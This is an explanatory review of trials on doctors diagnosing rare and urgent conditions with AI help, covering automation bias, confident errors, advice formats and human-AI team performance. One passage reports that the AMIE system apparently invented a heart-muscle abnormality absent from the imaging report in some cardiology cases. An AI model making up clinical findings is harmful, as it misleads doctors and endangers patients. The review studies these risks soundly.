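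### Confident mistakes

After each case, the doctors rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Among wrong diagnoses, ratings of 4 or 5 were much more common in the RaDaR group. The two percentages in the table refer to different totals because that group made fewer mistakes. Confident mistakes were still more common with RaDaR as a share of all cases, at about 60 in 180 (33%) compared with 39 in 200 (20%) with search alone.

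Doctors using RaDaR had doubts about only 31 of their 91 mistakes, compared with 105 of 144 for doctors using search alone. This doesn't mean that a confident doctor was less reliable with RaDaR, because doctors in both groups were about equally confident when they were right, and the RaDaR group was right more often. On these numbers, a confident diagnosis was correct at most about 60% of the time in either group.

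Such doubts matter if a hospital relies on its doctors to ask a specialist when they are unsure. If specialists corrected every mistake that a doctor had doubts about, 20% of the search group's cases would still be misdiagnosed, compared with 33% of the RaDaR group's, so the group with the weaker tool would do better. Real specialists would correct only some of these mistakes. The two groups would have equal error rates if specialists corrected about 61% of them, and the RaDaR group would do better if they corrected fewer. The search group would also need far more of the specialists' time, since its doctors had doubts about at least half of their cases.

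To catch an AI system's errors, doctors have to doubt plausible answers, and these results suggest that doctors using RaDaR didn't doubt them enough. However, the analysis was exploratory, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the confident mistakes were RaDaR's suggestions, so some may have been the doctors' own ideas.

### Who benefits

Doctors also diagnosed much more accurately with AI help in a study of rare diseases that orthopedic surgeons see, such as inherited bone and muscle disorders. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, asked 42 orthopedic physicians to diagnose 40 written cases from memory. The doctors then saw a main diagnosis and five alternatives from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each case, and diagnosed the same cases again. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among the 27 mid-level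 doctors and from 58.7% to 83.3% among the 15 senior ones. Claude's main diagnosis was right in 90% of the cases.

Both rounds took place on the same day and there was no control group, so part of the gain may come from seeing the cases a second time. The doctors also couldn't consult books or websites. In the RaDaR trial, search alone added more than 16 points, so the gain over doctors who could look things up would probably have been smaller.

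Across 1,680 pairs of answers, no doctor switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. But the study had little chance of detecting such a switch, because Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, and most of the doctors had already got those four wrong without help.

Doctors also often stayed wrong when Claude was right. They were wrong both before and after seeing Claude's suggestions in 437 of the 1,680 pairs. At most 168 of these can have involved the four cases that Claude got wrong, so in at least 269, a doctor read the right diagnosis at the top of Claude's answer and still gave a wrong one.

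Specialists in the disease seem to gain less from AI help. In Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, with help from OpenAI's o1. This help significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. When the right disease was missing from o1's list of ten, doctors often failed to improve, and some did worse than before. The study had only seven doctors at each of four levels of experience, so it could have missed a modest benefit for specialists.

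General cardiologists did better with AI help in a trial that gave them more realistic information. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 patients whose doctors suspected an inherited disease of the heart muscle. Nine general cardiologists worked from the reports and the original scans and heart tracings. Two of them assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, a medical LLM system from Google, and one without.

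Subspecialists then judged the assessments without knowing which ones AMIE had influenced. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of the others. Important content was missing from 17.8% of those made with AMIE and 37.4% of the others. The raters may sometimes have guessed which assessments were AI-assisted, since they criticized some of them for excessive detail.

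The cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably made up something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one, it described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. A general cardiologist could catch this error because the original report was at hand, but it is much harder for doctors to check claims about a disease they have never seen.

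### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To measure it, researchers need enough cases where the machine is wrong, so some insert errors deliberately.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

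| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so differences in skill affected accuracy only when the suggestions were wrong. The figures probably overstate the harm of wrong advice, because the comparison is with right advice, and a radiologist with no advice would probably have scored somewhere in between.

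Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into its answers. About 70% of each group consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower, NEJM Clinician reports.

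A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion may be showing automation bias or may have made the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) separated the two in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and an AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they didn't. The assistant's influence therefore accounted for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and chance could explain even that difference.

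The assistant still helped overall. Doctors included the right disease in their top three diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and doctors working without it couldn't consult anything else.

The 38.8% figure also weakens the case for deferral, because a human check works best when the person and the system make different mistakes. Other studies have also found overlapping mistakes. In each of the four orthopedic cases that Claude got wrong, most of the doctors were wrong too. Yu and colleagues found that LLMs tended to do better on patients whom the admitting doctors had assessed more accurately. The overlap was only partial, and in some cases the doctor was right and the LLM wrong, but a hospital can't assume that a doctor's errors are independent of the system's.

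For rare diseases, the doctors who gain most from good advice are therefore likely to be the least able to reject bad advice. The harm is limited, though, because a doctor who would otherwise get only 12% of such cases right can be misled into error on at most that 12%. Wrong advice can do much more damage when the doctor would otherwise have been right, as with a common illness that resembles a rare one.

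### Alerts during emergency calls

When someone's heart stops, a dispatcher who recognizes the emergency can tell the caller how to start chest compressions before an ambulance arrives. An AI system in Copenhagen analyzes emergency calls and estimates, every second, the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that used a computer to randomize whether the dispatcher would see the system's alert.

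The main analysis covers 654 calls in which the system suspected a cardiac arrest and a national register later confirmed one.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognized the cardiac arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The system itself worked as well as it had in earlier tests on recorded calls. Across the 169,049 calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. If the dispatchers who saw the alerts had followed all of them, they would have recognized 22 more cardiac arrests and recognized the others about 20 seconds sooner.

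The dispatchers had good reason to be skeptical, however. Fewer than 1% of the calls involved a cardiac arrest, and only 17.8% of the system's alerts were correct, so a dispatcher who ignored an alert was usually right. The system also gave no explanation for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, which left dispatchers with no reasoning to check.

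Whether the dispatchers should have followed every alert depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers in both groups had followed every alert, they would have detected 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional cardiac arrest detected, which may be acceptable on a normal day but not when every ambulance is already responding to a disaster.

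The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit. Recognition was 2.6 percentage points higher with alerts, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 points worse to 7 points better. Most of the calls the system detected were also easy for dispatchers. Those who saw no alert already recognized 90.5% of these cardiac arrests, so alerts could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 points.

AI help seems to have had more effect on decisions about stroke treatment, which are also urgent. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), the share of correct treatment choices rose from 60.0% to 84.6% among doctors who weren't stroke specialists, and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. Expert specialists did not clearly improve. Recommending a treatment may help more than raising an alarm, because it gives the doctor something specific to evaluate.

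There is still much less evidence from emergencies than from diagnosis. When Blomberg and colleagues published their trial, they knew of no other study of an AI system supporting dispatchers during live calls. Their trial tested a familiar kind of emergency. Neither it nor the stroke study shows how staff would respond to AI advice during a record flood or a new epidemic, when the advice is more likely to be wrong and there is less time to check it.

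### Better than either one alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

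The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI system, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI system was better, the two together did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the setups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI system, while people who are weak at it often overrule the system when it is right.

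*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis of generative AI, including LLMs, covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI system alone. AI agents did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

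If the pattern holds, AI will greatly help doctors with rare diseases, which most of them diagnose poorly without help, but they will still do worse than the best systems. The studies that report the necessary scores mostly fit this prediction. The table also includes two tasks from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration, and a trial of general medical cases (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The scores for that trial come from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

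| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare orthopedic diseases, mid-level doctors | 42% | 69% | 90% |
| Rare orthopedic diseases, senior doctors | 59% | 83% | 90% |
| General medical cases | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |

Identifying birds was the only task where people beat the AI system, and the only one where people working with AI did better than either alone. In the other tasks, AI help closed between an eighth and four fifths of the gap between people and AI. Senior orthopedic doctors closed more of the gap than mid-level ones, perhaps because they found it easier to recognize a right answer. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial closed the least. They had to decide what to ask the LLM, whereas the orthopedic doctors received its diagnosis for every case.

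The official hurricane forecasts of 2025 also fit the pattern. The forecasters did worse than DeepMind's model at predicting most storm paths, where the model was very strong, and better at predicting wind speeds in the eastern Pacific, where it was weaker. But nobody measured how the forecasters would have done without AI.

The results suggest that a doctor's approval adds little safety if the doctor knows less than the system and has no other evidence. They don't show that hospitals should let AI systems diagnose rare diseases alone, since in practice a doctor can also examine the patient and order tests.

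### Ways of handing over the decision

The format of the advice can change how often doctors follow it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4.

| GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists who followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
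|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first answer) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The radiologists were far more likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis when it was at the top of a ranked list. This is worrying because RaDaR, DeepRare and most other rare-disease tools produce such lists. The short justifications in a list may make it seem that the first diagnosis was fairly compared with the others and found to be the best, even though a list should, in theory, encourage doctors to consider alternatives.

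However, GPT-4 wrote the answers in each of the three formats separately and got different cases wrong in each, so the groups differed in more than format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. That restriction left fewer cases and removed the ones where the format had mattered most.

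A warning about doubtful advice can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT was on medical tests, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each answer. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

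The traffic light used the average rating from three LLMs from different families. This should work well for mistakes that only one model makes, but if all three miss a rare disease, the light may be green for the wrong diagnosis. In addition, half of the advice was wrong, which is far more than users of a good system would normally encounter. If a system were wrong one time in 20, warnings would have fewer errors to catch, and false warnings could cause a larger share of the harm.

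Doctors can also answer first and see the AI system's suggestion afterwards. This might protect them from being steered too early, and it leaves a record of what they thought before seeing it. Doctors in the RaDaR, orthopedic and blood-disease studies worked this way, but none of these studies had a comparison group that saw the AI system's answer first, so they can't show whether the order matters.

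None of the trials described here tested a system that withholds its suggestion when its confidence is low, which is the design closest to deferral. The mammogram results suggest that withholding wrong suggestions could prevent many errors. But the system would have to identify which suggestions were wrong, and doctors might take a missing suggestion to mean that nothing was unusual.

Some evidence supports giving the person and the system different parts of the work. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. The average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, they found that experiments with some division of labor had better results than those without, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the person and the system working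 alone. These experiments may have differed in other ways too. The Boston study of unsolved rare-disease cases also divided the work, with the model proposing explanations and experts checking them.

It is less clear whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor showing the AI system's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. LLMs can give reasons in ordinary language, which may be easier to check than older systems' explanations, but the comparison doesn't prove that explanations caused the gains.

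### From written cases to patients

Every patient in the RaDaR trial had a rare disease, and the doctors probably knew this, since the enrollment form asked for their views on using LLMs to diagnose rare diseases. In an ordinary clinic, most patients have something common. Suppose doctors consult RaDaR about 1,000 patients, ten of whom have a rare disease. A gain of 21 percentage points would mean about two more correct diagnoses among the ten. If RaDaR's suggestions led the doctors to misdiagnose three of the other 990, the total number of correct diagnoses would fall. A missed rare disease may do more harm than a few unnecessary tests, but doctors might still do better to save such a tool for patients whose illness ordinary tests haven't explained.

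The doctors in these trials also used the AI systems only briefly. Doctors in the RaDaR trial each spent about 20 minutes on the five cases with AI help. Over months, doctors might learn which suggestions to distrust, or they might check less and less because the system is usually right. In Yu and colleagues' study, the doctors learned the true diagnosis after each case, which would help them judge the system. Doctors in practice seldom learn it so quickly.

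Few of the participants were specialists in the diseases they had to diagnose. Yu and colleagues' study included 14 hematologists, while the subspecialists in the cardiology trial only rated other doctors' work. These trials are therefore better evidence about helping general doctors than about what happens when a system refers a difficult case to a leading expert.

Almost none of the trials measured what happened to patients, because the cases were invented or already solved. The Danish trial is an exception. The patient's heart started beating again in 31.8% of the calls with a visible alert and 28.9% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial took 16 months and 169,049 calls to collect 654 cardiac arrests. Chen and colleagues expect that a trial of RaDaR in routine care could take years, because patients with rare diseases are few and take a long time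 to diagnose.
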